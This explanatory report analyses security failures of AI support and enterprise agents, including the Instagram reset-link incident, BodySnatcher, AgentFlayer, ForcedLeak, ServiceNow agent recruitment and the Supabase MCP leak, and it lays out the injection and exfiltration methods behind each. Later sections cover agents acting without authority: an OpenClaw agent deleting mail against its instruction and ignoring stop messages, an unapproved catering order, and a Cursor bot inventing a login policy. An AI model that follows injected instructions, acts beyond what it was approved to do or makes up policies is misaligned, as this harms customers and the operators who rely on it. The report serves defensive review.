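An impostor can write a detailed, worried message about a lost password as easily as the owner can, so the message should barely change the odds that the requester is the owner. Suppose 99 of every 100 recovery requests are genuine, so the odds start at 99 to 1. The company sends a code to the address on file. If 95% of owners can read it back but only one impostor in 1,000 can, a correct code raises the odds to about 94,000 to 1. If the company instead sends the code to an address the requester has just typed in, owners and impostors can both read it back every time, so the odds stay at 99 to 1 even though the exchange looks like a security check.

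Odds of 99 to 1 that a requester is genuine may not be good enough, because attackers decide how many requests they send, and the share of impostors rises once word spreads that a method works.

Strict checks can lock out genuine owners. People ask for account recovery because they have lost a password, a phone or a mailbox, so some of them will fail any test that relies on the address on file. Krebs quotes a security blog's complaint that recovering a locked Instagram account can take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. A company has good reason to offer these owners another way to recover their accounts, provided it asks for other evidence that an impostor would struggle to produce.

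### How strangers received Instagram reset links

Meta (2026), which owns Instagram, announced in March that its AI support assistant would resolve account problems "from start to finish" and typically answer in under five seconds. Meta said the assistant could reset passwords, among other actions. It had also begun offering the assistant to people who could not log in, starting with selected cases in the US and Canada.

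The fullest account of what went wrong is Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general. A person locked out of Instagram could ask the AI-assisted recovery system, High Touch Support, to email a reset link. The system should have sent the link only if the address the person gave matched the one on the account, but because of a bug, it sent the link even when they didn't match. Whoever received the link could choose a new password and, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, log in.

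The attackers' own video shows a slightly different sequence. According to Krebs, the assistant linked a new address to the account and sent it a one-time code, which allowed a password reset. In both versions, the requester proved control of an address unrelated to the account. The attackers also made their connection appear to come from near the victim's home. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) suggests that the assistant relied on location, since Meta had said in December that its systems were better than ever at recognising familiar devices and places. Location is weak evidence because everyone else in the owner's town would pass the same test.

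| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Meta begins the assistant's global rollout |
| 17 April | The breach begins, according to Meta's filing in Maine |
| 31 May | Instructions spread on Telegram; Meta discovers the flaw, turns off the tool and cancels unused reset links |
| 1 June | A Meta spokesman says the issue is resolved |
| 5 June | Meta writes to Nebraska's attorney general and promises to repair the check before relaunching the tool |
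| 12 June | Meta dates its notice to users, which says the bug is fixed |
| 19 June | Date of user notification in the Maine listing |

By Meta's dates, attackers could exploit the flaw for just over six weeks. The period may have been longer, since Engadget cites a report by the news site 404 Media that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March.

When Meta's spokesman said on 1 June that the problem was "resolved", he evidently meant that Meta had closed the route by turning off the tool, because four days later Meta still described the repair as future work. Attacks continued after the announcement, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Some of these attacks may have involved accounts that attackers had already entered, but the reports do not settle this.

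News reports also disagree about whether 20,225 is the minimum or maximum number of victims. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, wrote that Meta had notified at least 20,225 people. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20000 accounts* uses both "at least" and "up to" 20,225. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 as the total number of people affected.

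"Up to" is probably the right wording for the national total. In the Nebraska letter, Meta counts 37 users in that state whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication and whose accounts an outsider had likely entered. It calls 37 an upper bound because some of those people may have been the real owners regaining access. If Meta counted the national total the same way, that total is an upper bound too. Meta wrote on 5 June that it still intended to send formal notices, so not everyone had received one when the figure came out.

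### What the attackers could reach

An intruder could read an account's direct messages and see the owner's date of birth and contact details. Meta's notice to users, *Notice of security incident* (2026), says the intruder may also have reached connected Facebook and Threads accounts. Meta told Nebraska that it did not know what personal information, if any, the attackers had accessed. TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026) says they most likely took data but offers no direct evidence.

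Attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's Chief Master Sergeant with pro-Iranian images. The first press report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, also linked the takeover of the cosmetics retailer Sephora's account to the method. Other attackers took short usernames to resell. They claimed these were worth more than half a million dollars, but nobody appears to have checked that figure. Small firms can be targets too, since hijackers have blackmailed businesses that rely on Instagram for marketing, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026).

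Meta turned off the tool, required everyone whose account might have been affected to pass a security check before logging in again, and told them to reset their passwords. It also began reviewing similar recovery systems across its platforms.

### What two-factor authentication stopped

Early reports disagreed about whether the attack defeated two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code from the owner's phone. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that the hackers had bypassed it entirely. Krebs reported on 1 June that the hackers said their method failed against any account with two-factor authentication.

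Krebs's version is correct. Meta's letter supports it, and Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to say that attackers had targeted accounts with two-factor authentication with password resets but had not compromised them. The hackers' admission is especially good evidence because they had reason to boast. The confusion probably arose because an attacker could request a reset without the second factor but could not log in with the new password alone. Krebs thinks that even a code sent by text message, the weakest second factor Instagram offers, would likely have blocked the attack.

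Meta's total therefore leaves out people with two-factor authentication whose passwords attackers reset but whose accounts they could not enter.

### Was this prompt injection?

*The Meta AI exploit*, from the CyberSec Guru blog that Krebs quotes, attributes the takeovers to a "prompt injection flaw" but also calls the case a classic confused deputy. In its letter, Meta describes a more ordinary bug in "a separate code path" and states that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". Willison (2026) thinks the case hardly qualifies as prompt injection, and blames the decision to let a support bot complete an account takeover in one step.

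The video that Willison describes suggests that the attack is better described as a missing address check than as a model tricked into overriding its instructions. The attacker simply asks. A model that resisted every attempt to override its instructions might still have passed on a polite request for a reset link, because handling such requests was its job. A working address check would have stopped the attack even if the model had believed everything the attacker wrote.

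Meta's account still deserves some caution, because one of the company's lawyers signed the letter and Meta benefits if readers blame an ordinary bug rather than its new AI product. The letter doesn't include the model's instructions. If the model was instructed to refuse addresses that were not on file, the attackers did persuade it to break a rule, and the "prompt injection" label would be partly right. Meta also doesn't say whether the faulty code path existed before the assistant did, but the two were closely connected, since Meta took the path out of service by disabling the assistant.

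Other businesses that classify the case as prompt injection may buy a filter for hostile messages, but such a filter probably would not have flagged a polite request to reset a password.

Meta said in March that it was "rigorously testing each of these AI systems" to protect against bias and to ensure consistency and accuracy, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026). An assistant could meet all of these aims and still send a reset link to the wrong person.

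### Other customer-service agents with weak identity checks

Similar flaws exist at other companies. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes research that Inti De Ceukelaire presented at DEF CON 34, a security conference. The research earned more than $50,000 in a few weekends from bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. The payments suggest that the companies took the findings seriously. But the article doesn't include the number of agents that resisted the attacks, so readers can't tell how common the flaws are. De Ceukelaire is a founding member of Intigriti, which runs bounty programmes and benefits from interest in this kind of work.

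Some agents trusted the sender's address that a mail program displays, which whoever writes the email can fake. Mail systems have separate checks against forgery, but some agents did not properly check that the sender owned the account. They looked up the victim's account because the victim's address appeared on the message. In some cases, the attacker could also receive a copy of the reply.

A message can come from a customer's own mail system even though the customer requested nothing. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe how an attacker could cause that system to send the agent an authentic message containing the attacker's words. The message would pass any check on its origin. A company therefore needs evidence that the customer wants the particular action before its agent makes a payment or changes an account.

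In other cases, the mail system and the account system interpret the same email address differently, because the rules for addresses allow some unusual forms. The mail system might interpret such an address as the attacker's and confirm that the attacker controls it, while the account system extracts the victim's address from it and returns the victim's profile. Testing either system alone would not reveal the problem, because each follows its own rules. To prevent this, software can convert the address into an account number when it authenticates the customer, and use only that number from then on.

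Companies also checked customers less strictly on some channels than on others. One chat agent limited how often a person could guess a verification code. A company's phone line may have no such limit, or may accept the caller's number as proof of identity, even though callers can fake it. De Ceukelaire took over one account by guessing the last four digits of a US Social Security number.

Four digits have 10,000 possible combinations. If a company allows three guesses per account across all channels, an attacker has a 0.03% chance of success. If its phone line allows three guesses per call and doesn't count guesses from earlier calls, 1,000 calls raise the chance to 30%, and 3,334 calls cover every combination. Strengthening the chat agent would make no difference, because the attacker would use the phone.

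An agent can also mistake an attacker's text for permission. In one of the article's examples, an attacker writes an email that appears to quote an earlier approval from the company's staff. The support software displays the quotation as a real message from a colleague, and the agent issues a $4,200 refund. This is the email version of the forged chat history that Kaya and colleagues found in website plugins. Asking an employee to approve each refund may not help, because an email can show the employee a harmless request while giving the agent a different one.

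### Agents with more rights than the person asking

At Instagram, an attacker still had to log in after resetting the password, so two-factor authentication could still stop them. When an agent can act within the conversation, the attacker doesn't need to log in. AppOmni, the security company whose researcher Aaron Costello criticised ServiceNow's default settings, found an example in ServiceNow's software. Costello named the flaw BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420).

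ServiceNow's customers use its platform for IT support and other internal work, and can connect outside chat programs to it. To check that a chat program was genuine, the platform relied on a secret that ServiceNow had made identical for all its customers. It then accepted an email address as proof of which employee was writing. An outsider who had the secret and an employee's email address could therefore pose as that employee, even an administrator.

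AppOmni considers the impersonation alone a fairly small risk, because the outsider could send messages but not see the replies. The risk became much greater with an example AI agent that ServiceNow supplied to customers, which could create records anywhere in the system. In AppOmni's demonstration, one request in an administrator's name led this agent to create a new user and give it administrator rights. The agent handled the steps in between, so the attacker did not need to see its replies. Two-factor authentication and the company's single sign-on (one login for all its software) did not stop the attack, because it never went through a login page.

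AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later. ServiceNow also removed the example agent. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and nobody had seen it exploited when AppOmni disclosed it, according to TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*. AppOmni calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability so far, which also helps the company advertise its own products.

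The US National Vulnerability Database, quoted in TechInformed's *The BodySnatcher breach that wasn't*, describes the flaw as one user impersonating another, while GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* classes it as "execution with unnecessary privileges". Both descriptions fit, since AppOmni's demonstration needed both a false identity and an agent with far more power than most requests require.

Excessive access causes trouble even when the system correctly identifies the person making a request. *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede's poster at DEF CON 34, describes a month of attacks on two agents that employees used through the messaging service Slack. One helped with IT and security, and the other helped software developers. The agents carried out requests through service accounts, which belong to software rather than to a person. These accounts had more access than the employees making the requests,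 so an employee could use an agent to get things their own account would not allow.

Beede found that an agent leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data in Slack conversations with several participants. Access to the code-sharing site GitHub also continued after a user had explicitly disconnected it. Two agents are too few to show how common these faults are, but group conversations pose the same problem in customer support. Intercom's Fin, for example, replies to everyone on an email thread by default. Authenticating the customer who asked does not establish that the other recipients are allowed to read the answer.

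### Order lookups at the lamp shop

Suppose a woman posts a photo of her new lamp and mentions where she bought it. A stranger who knows her email address forges a message from her to the shop, reporting a cracked shade and copying in his own address. Depending on her mail provider's settings and the shop's, the message may bounce or land in spam. If it gets through, the agent uses the order tool to find her $89 purchase and issues a credit code. If the agent replies only to her, she gets a puzzling apology and the shop loses up to $89. If it replies to everyone on the message, the stranger gets the code too.

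Better protection against forged email would stop this attack, but it wouldn't help when the wrong person writes from the customer's real mailbox. Suppose another customer has left her partner and moved to a new flat. She orders a lamp using the email address the couple used to share, and he can still open that mailbox. He writes from it to ask where the parcel went. The message comes from the email address on the order, so it passes every check on the sender. The order tool returns her new home address, and the agent includes it in the reply.

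Asking for the order number would not stop him, because the shop's confirmation email is in the same mailbox. A code sent to the email address on file would reach him too. The shop could avoid this particular harm by never including delivery addresses in replies, since the real customer already knows her own.

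## How can a support request expose a company's records?

The lamp shop's order tool returns the orders for one email address at a time, so a stranger who misuses it learns about one customer. Larger companies often let their agents search a whole customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database of a company's customers and its dealings with them. If a hostile message can manipulate such an agent, one support request can expose the records of many people who never contacted support.

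### From the public form to the customer database

An outsider fills in a public form or writes to a support address. Software saves the text as a ticket, a case or a sales lead. A model reads that record as soon as it arrives or when an employee asks about it. If the text leads the model to request a search, the software around the model runs the search with the agent's credentials. The results then reach the outsider through an email, an image request or a field that the outsider can read.

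The agent is then a confused deputy. The outsider has no account in the customer database, but the agent does, so the outsider can get any record the agent may read, even if the database enforces its permissions correctly.

Tamir Ishay Sharbat of Zenity described this gap at the Black Hat conference in August 2025. SC Media quoted him as saying that agents often have filters on their inputs and outputs, but "there's no filter between the LLM and its tools". At the same event, Rich Harang of the chipmaker Nvidia gave designers this rule: "if the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it". The rule is useful for examining a support agent, because a reviewer can list what the tools return without guessing how persuasive the next hostile email will be. It is too pessimistic as a prediction, since many injected commands fail.

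### A copy of McKinsey's agent

In late October 2024, Microsoft published a video of a customer-service agent that McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. The agent monitored an inbox for client requests. It looked up the client's earlier projects, chose a suitable consultant and emailed that consultant the request with some background, all without human involvement.

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a simplified replica of McKinsey's system. Zenity did not breach the original. The replica ran whenever a new email reached its inbox. It had a file naming the representative for each account, a tool for retrieving records from Salesforce (a widely used CRM system), and a tool for sending email. *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the replica used a Salesforce sandbox, or test environment, so no real customer records leaked. McKinsey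 may also have had restrictions that the video did not show.

The researchers used a series of emails that worked without anyone clicking or approving anything. One made the agent reply with the name of its account file, and another made it list its tools. These names let the researchers write more specific instructions. The second part of Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how they used further emails to obtain the full contents of the file and then the Salesforce records.

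The reply contained dozens of records, as many as would fit in one email, although Zenity describes the result as the theft of an entire CRM. Zenity estimates that the agent could leak about 100 rows of a file at a time, so an attacker would need about 200 emails to copy a list of 20,000 customers. A script could send those in an afternoon, so the size limit of an email gives little protection unless someone notices the replies.

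Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid the researchers $8,000. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggested that a classifier now blocked the hostile messages before they reached the agent. The agent's capabilities had not changed, so a reworded message that got past the classifier could still work.

Restricting the email tool to the company's own addresses would have been more reliable. The agent's job was to send requests to colleagues, so it never needed to email anyone outside the company. The restriction would have blocked every reply to the attacker, whatever the model generated. Zenity instead advises builders to specify exactly which addresses can trigger an agent. That suits an inbox with a few known correspondents, but a support address has to accept mail from strangers.

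### What the count of 3,500 agents means

*Pwn the Enterprise*, which accompanied Zenity's conference talk, reports that the researchers found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. Later descriptions of this number differ. Mitchell writes that over 3,500 public agents "remain wide open to similar prompt injections", while Zenity Labs said in a press release that over 3,000 can reveal their internal tools.

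An agent that anyone can reach may have no private data to steal. For example, a visitor might get an agent to list its tools, but find that it only answers questions about opening hours from a public web page. The count is therefore good evidence that outsiders can find many of these agents, but it doesn't show how many would leak a customer database.

Zenity Labs' *Agentic Recon* describes a later scan that found tens of thousands of agents by guessing the web addresses of their demonstration pages. This larger total presumably includes both agents that are open to anyone and agents that require a login, since the server responds differently to each. Zenity found a confidential document from a Fortune 500 company in one of the agents, though it says that a public agent is not necessarily vulnerable.

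This method finds web pages, so it could miss an agent that, like Zenity's replica, only receives email. The number of agents built like the replica is unknown and could be larger or smaller than 3,500.

Copilot Studio agents used to be public by default, but Microsoft now requires a login by default. Microsoft (2026) also advises administrators to look for misconfigured agents, including those that lack authentication or are shared with a whole organisation. Neither requiring a login nor restricting sharing would protect an agent that runs on incoming email, because the senders never log in.

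### A web form and an expired domain

Salesforce also has a platform for building agents, Agentforce. In July 2025, Noma Security found a way to steal sales data through it and named the attack ForcedLeak. The attack began with Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns submissions from a company's website form into leads, or records of prospective customers. Support desks use a similar feature, web-to-case, and Zenity found hundreds of web-to-case forms through Google searches.

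*ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), a security forum repost of Noma's report, explains that the form suited an attacker because its description field accepted 42,000 characters, or about 7,000 words. The fields for names, company and email address held only 40 or 80 characters. Noma put its instructions in the description field, where they had no effect until an employee asked Agentforce to check the lead and answer the person's questions.

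Some of those "questions" were requests for information about the company's other leads. Agentforce looked up their email addresses and put them into the URL of an image in its answer. When the answer appeared, the request for the image sent the email addresses to Noma's server. The employee had used the product as intended and was presumably entitled to see the leads, so checking the employee's permissions would not have stopped the theft.

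Salesforce defended against this by letting its pages load images only from a list of trusted domains, but the registration of one domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. In *ForcedLeak*, Willison calls the attack a classic case of the lethal trifecta, with an image used to send the data out.

Noma says it had to get around the list to steal the data, and presents the expired domain as the way to do so. But the list also included every address under Amazon's main cloud domain, where anyone can rent storage, so the expired domain may not have been the only gap. Noma does not describe testing another. Superhuman's email assistant had a similar problem with a Google domain.

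The Hacker News (2025) gives ForcedLeak a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Noma reported it on 28 July. Salesforce took back the domain and from 8 September enforced a list of trusted web addresses for its agents. Administrators had to add any outside domains their agents needed to the list, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. A Salesforce spokesperson told Salesforce Ben that the patches prevent agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. That blocks the route Noma used to send data out, but text from a form can still influence the agent.

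Another company, Capsule Security, later demonstrated an attack called PipeLeak, in which text in a public lead form again made an Agentforce agent retrieve CRM data. This time the agent emailed the data using a tool it already had, and Capsule found no limit on the amount it could send, according to Claw Times. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that Salesforce attributed this route to how the customer had configured the agent. Salesforce recommended that a person approve such actions and, according to Claw Times, later made approval the default for email.

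Capsule also attacked Copilot Studio through a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. TechTarget reports that the flaw it used, called ShareLeak, let attackers extract sensitive customer data. So about a year after the first fixes, researchers could still steal records through public forms on both platforms.

In August 2025, Zenity showed how a hostile support case could make Einstein, Salesforce's AI assistant, replace the email address of every contact. Messages meant for customers would then have gone through the attacker's mail server. A week later, on 14 August, Salesforce announced a confirmation requirement for updates to customers' contact details, according to its *Security Advisories*. Salesforce does not mention Zenity in the notice, but the timing suggests a connection.

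On 25 August, Salesforce extended the confirmation requirement to actions such as cancelling an order and resetting a password. For actions that companies build themselves, Salesforce only recommends confirmation. The protection also depends on who confirms. An employee may notice an unexpected password reset, but if the agent asks the person in the chat, a hostile customer will say yes.

### When one ServiceNow agent recruits another

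Limiting each agent's tools may not help if one agent can ask another to do a task for it. ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can discover each other and pass tasks to one another. In November 2025, AppOmni showed how an attacker could exploit this with what it calls second-order prompt injection.

Suppose one agent can only read and summarise tickets, and another can change customer records. An attacker writes an instruction in a ticket. The first agent cannot carry it out, so it passes the instruction to the second agent, which can. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes this pattern, in which an agent with few privileges uses one with more. An attacker could use this method to copy data, modify records or gain further privileges, according to The Hacker News (2025). AppOmni says the attack could work even with ServiceNow's protection features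 turned on.

For a reviewer, the relevant set of tools is then larger than the one on an agent's own settings page. If T(a) is the set of tools that agent *a* has, and *a* can call agents *b* to *k*, directly or through others, its effective reach is:

R(a) = T(a) ∪ T(b) ∪ … ∪ T(k)

If ten agents can all call each other, there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible handovers between them. An attacker who takes over any one agent through a support ticket may be able to use the tools of all ten, so an agent that looks harmless on its own can be as dangerous as the most powerful agent in the team.

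At the time, ServiceNow grouped agents into teams and made them discoverable by default, according to a summary on daily.dev. ServiceNow said the feature worked as designed. AppOmni's Aaron Costello agreed that it was not a bug and found that alarming, because it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". A vendor can fix a bug for all its customers, as ServiceNow did with BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420), but a risky default stays in place until each customer learns about it and changes it.

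There is a reasonable case for turning discovery on by default, as ServiceNow does. Customers buy several agents partly so that the agents can share work, and connecting every pair by hand would be tedious. But a team of ten agents has 90 possible handovers, and a customer probably needs only a few of them. If discovery were off at first, someone would have to decide which ones to allow. The default lets customers skip that part of a security review.

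AppOmni advises customers to have a person supervise agents' actions, turn off settings that let agents act autonomously, and separate agents by duty. It also recommends monitoring agents with its own product, AgentGuard. AppOmni (2025) launched the ServiceNow version of AgentGuard on 19 November, the same month its research became news. Customers can follow the rest of the advice without buying anything.

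These accounts describe the defaults in November 2025, and ServiceNow may have changed whether new agents are discoverable since then. An administrator has to check the setting on each agent.

### The developer who asked to see the latest tickets

Supabase hosts databases for software developers. It also offers a server that connects those databases to AI assistants through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models tools. In mid-2025, the security company General Analysis showed how an attacker could use a support ticket to reach private data through this connection, even though the support desk in this case had no AI agent.

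Pomerium, which sells access-control software, lists three parties with different rights in the test database. A customer could create a support ticket and add messages to it. A human support worker could read and answer tickets but could not open sensitive tables. A developer used the coding tool Cursor, whose assistant connected to the database with a key that bypassed row-level security, the rules that determine which rows each user can see.

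The developer asked the assistant to show the latest tickets. Willison (2025) explains in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that the assistant then read customers' messages while it had unrestricted access to the database. One message contained instructions for the assistant. According to a guide by mcp.directory, the assistant followed them and read a table of secret tokens. It then wrote the contents into the attacker's support ticket, where the attacker could read them as an ordinary reply.

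The human support worker could not have opened the table, even if they had believed the message. It caused damage only because someone with more access read it through a model. Pomerium notes that the attack violated no database permissions, since the key allowed everything the assistant did. Unusually, the data never went to an unfamiliar web address, so blocking images, links and outgoing email would not have stopped the attack.

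Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes the demonstration as a scenario someone could create with a default MCP server and Cursor. The mcp.directory guide, updated in June 2026, recommends exposing only the features an assistant needs, such as the database and the documentation. That would not have prevented this attack, which needed only the database. With a read-only connection, the assistant could not have written the tokens into the ticket, but they would still have been in its context, and another tool might have sent them out.

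The same route exists in other products. Zenity found hundreds of email addresses that automatically turned incoming mail into tickets in Jira, a system that software teams use to track work. In its demonstration, a developer asked Cursor to look at a hostile ticket, and Cursor collected secret keys from the developer's machine. Cursor had refused a direct request to find such keys but searched for them once the researchers called them by another name.

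### Would a review have found these flaws?

| Case | Who could write the input | What the agent could read | How data left | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replica in Copilot Studio | Anyone who emailed the support address | An account file and a test CRM | The agent's email tool | Microsoft blocked the researchers' messages |
| ForcedLeak | Anyone who filled in a public sales form | The company's sales leads | An image request to an expired trusted domain | Salesforce recovered the domain and enforced trusted addresses |
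| ServiceNow | Someone able to put text in a ticket | Whatever the recruited agents could read | The recruited agents' tools | ServiceNow kept the design; customers can restrict it |
| Supabase | A customer who opened a ticket | The whole database | A message in the attacker's own ticket | Developers can limit which features the server exposes |

All four cases are researchers' demonstrations. Attackers did steal Salesforce customers' data in the summer of 2025, but the methods Mitchell describes relied on deceiving employees. At Workday, the attackers pretended to work in human resources or IT. At Google, they tricked administrators into installing a fake version of a Salesforce tool. The thefts show that criminals want CRM data and suggest that they did not yet need an agent to get it.

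Microsoft treated the Copilot Studio case as a critical flaw in its platform, while Zenity has called its own demonstration agent misconfigured. Both descriptions are fair, because the platform let hostile text direct the agent's use of its tools, and the builder had connected a public inbox to a whole CRM and an unrestricted email tool. A reviewer could have found the builder's mistake in a few minutes, without attempting an attack or knowing how the model works, by asking who could write to the agent and whom it could write to.

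ForcedLeak was more clearly the vendor's fault. Salesforce kept the list of trusted domains, and a routine check of their registrations would have found the expired one. A customer's reviewer probably wouldn't have thought to check this. But the reviewer could have noticed that an agent with access to every lead was reading text from strangers, and asked why it needed every lead to answer a question about one. If the agent had only had access to the lead in question, the attacker would have obtained only the information they had typed in.

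ServiceNow chose the risky default, and its customers could change it. A review that approved agents one at a time might have missed the problem, because the danger came from how the agents were connected. Adding a new agent could also change what previously approved agents were able to reach.

The Supabase case would have been the easiest to miss. A careful reviewer of the support desk would have approved both the form, which had very few rights, and the support workers' limited accounts. The developer's assistant was not part of the support desk and may not have been on anyone's list of agents. To find the flaw, the reviewer would have had to check what else read the tickets and what access it had.

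These judgments probably overstate somewhat what a reviewer would have caught, because they were made after researchers had published their findings. A reviewer in 2024 might not have realized that data could leave through an image address or a support ticket. But in the Copilot Studio, ForcedLeak and Supabase cases, the agent could read far more records than its task required. That was easier to see, and a reviewer could have objected to it without predicting how an attacker would use it.

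## What fails without an attacker, and who is responsible?

The lamp shop's agent can cost the shop money even if everyone who writes to it is honest. Suppose the customer with the cracked shade asks whether the shop will pay an electrician to check the wiring. The system prompt has no rule for this because the owner never considered it, and the agent replies that the shop will pay. The $150 limit on credit codes doesn't apply, because the agent has only sent an email, but the customer may hire an electrician because of that email.

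### A login rule that did not exist

In April 2025, an AI support bot for the coding tool Cursor told users about a login policy that did not exist. Users had found that switching devices logged them out, and those who asked why got an email from "Sam", the bot, which called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new policy, as Fortune reports. eWeek quotes the explanation: "Cursor is designed to work with one device per subscription". Cofounder Michael Truell told users on Reddit that they were free to use Cursor on several machines, and called the email "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot", according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*. Fortune mentions reports of cancelled subscriptions and eWeek mentions threats to cancel, but neither gives a number.

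The users' question assumed that the logouts had a reason, and the bot made one up. A knowledge base does little to prevent this because it describes the policies a company has and rarely lists the ones it doesn't, so the retrieved text may not contradict a plausible invented policy. The lamp shop owner's ten test emails probably wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because she wrote them about situations she had already thought of.

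### A thousand addresses in every email

An ordinary programming mistake can also send messages to the wrong people. On 25 April 2026, Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore food company, exposed the email addresses of more than 95,000 customers (Chee, 2026, *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed*). No LLM agent was involved. An employee had asked a generative AI tool for a program to send a mass email in batches, but had not asked for recipients to be hidden from each other. The program put 1,000 customers on each message, so each customer could see the other 999 addresses.

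The faulty code differed from the correct code by a couple of brackets. The employee tested it by reading activity logs, which showed that the program had run, but never looked at the test email itself. Looking at the email might not have revealed the error either. Both versions of the code would have produced the same email with a single test address, so a useful test needed at least two.

Singapore's data-protection regulator blamed human error rather than a malfunction in the AI tool. It found that the company had relied on one employee, with no review of the work and no policy on using AI. This was the company's first use of an AI tool in its operations. Two employees now check every bulk email, and the company has promised an independent technical review of AI-written code that involves personal data. It will also add software that blocks mass emails with several addresses in one field,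 even if both employees miss the mistake.

### An instruction lost in a full inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it to do nothing until she approved. The agent began deleting mail anyway. She explained that the instruction had worked on a small "toy inbox", but her real inbox was so large that it "triggered compaction" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

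A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, the system prompt P, the user's instruction I, the retrieved mail Mₜ and the tool descriptions Ω must all fit within some limit L:

|P| + |I| + |Mₜ| + |Ω| ≤ L

The bars stand for length in tokens. With a small inbox, Mₜ stays short and the instruction remains. With a large one, the total approaches L, and the software replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue says compaction removed her instruction to wait, although the agent evidently still had its task of clearing out mail.

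Goldman (2026) reports that Yue had tested the agent for weeks, far more testing than the lamp shop's owner did. But more weeks on the same inbox would not have helped, because none of those tests came near the limit. Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The lamp shop is less exposed to this failure because its rules are in the system prompt, which the platform resends with every call.

She also sent three messages within about three minutes ordering the agent to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer. The model receives a stop message in a chat as more text, unless the surrounding software treats it as a command to end the program.

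Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, reports a loss of over 200 emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete. The agent's notes, in the screenshot that Willison describes, refer to clearing out "old" mail, so "entire" is probably an exaggeration.

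Agents can also commit money without permission. Semafor's *How I jailbroke an OpenClaw PR agent* mentions one that lost its email access after placing a £1,426 catering order nobody had approved.

### How often companies withdraw their agents

A survey commissioned by Sinch, which sells communications software, suggests that serious problems are common. According to ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*, 74% of more than 2,500 business leaders said they had shut down or rolled back an AI agent for customer communications because of governance failures. The most common reason was concern about exposing customer data (31%), followed by hallucinations or risks to the brand (22%) and difficulty auditing the agent's actions (16%).

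The 74% is the share of companies that have withdrawn at least one agent, perhaps briefly, not the share of agents that fail. It also doesn't separate attacks from mistakes. The figure was 81% among companies that described their safeguards as fully mature. Sinch thinks these companies notice failures sooner. They may also run more agents, which gives them more chances to withdraw one.

### Why Air Canada had to pay

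The best-known legal decision about a support chatbot concerns a promise the company had not authorised. Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the chatbot's answer that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The answer also linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out claims after travel.

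Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within a week. The airline refused, although one of its employees later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

| What Moffatt had to prove | Why the tribunal accepted it |
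|---|---|
| The airline owed a duty of care | It was providing a service to a consumer |
| The statement was untrue or misleading | The chatbot contradicted the airline's own policy page |
| The airline was negligent | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | A customer could not know which part of the website was right |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown last-minute at full price |

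Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for the chatbot because it was part of the airline's website. When the airline pointed out that the correct policy was one click away, Rivers replied that it had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never submitted the relevant ones.

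The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The damages appear to be C$20 too low. The fares and charges listed in the decision give a difference of C$670.88, and the tribunal seems to have made two addition errors of C$10 each.

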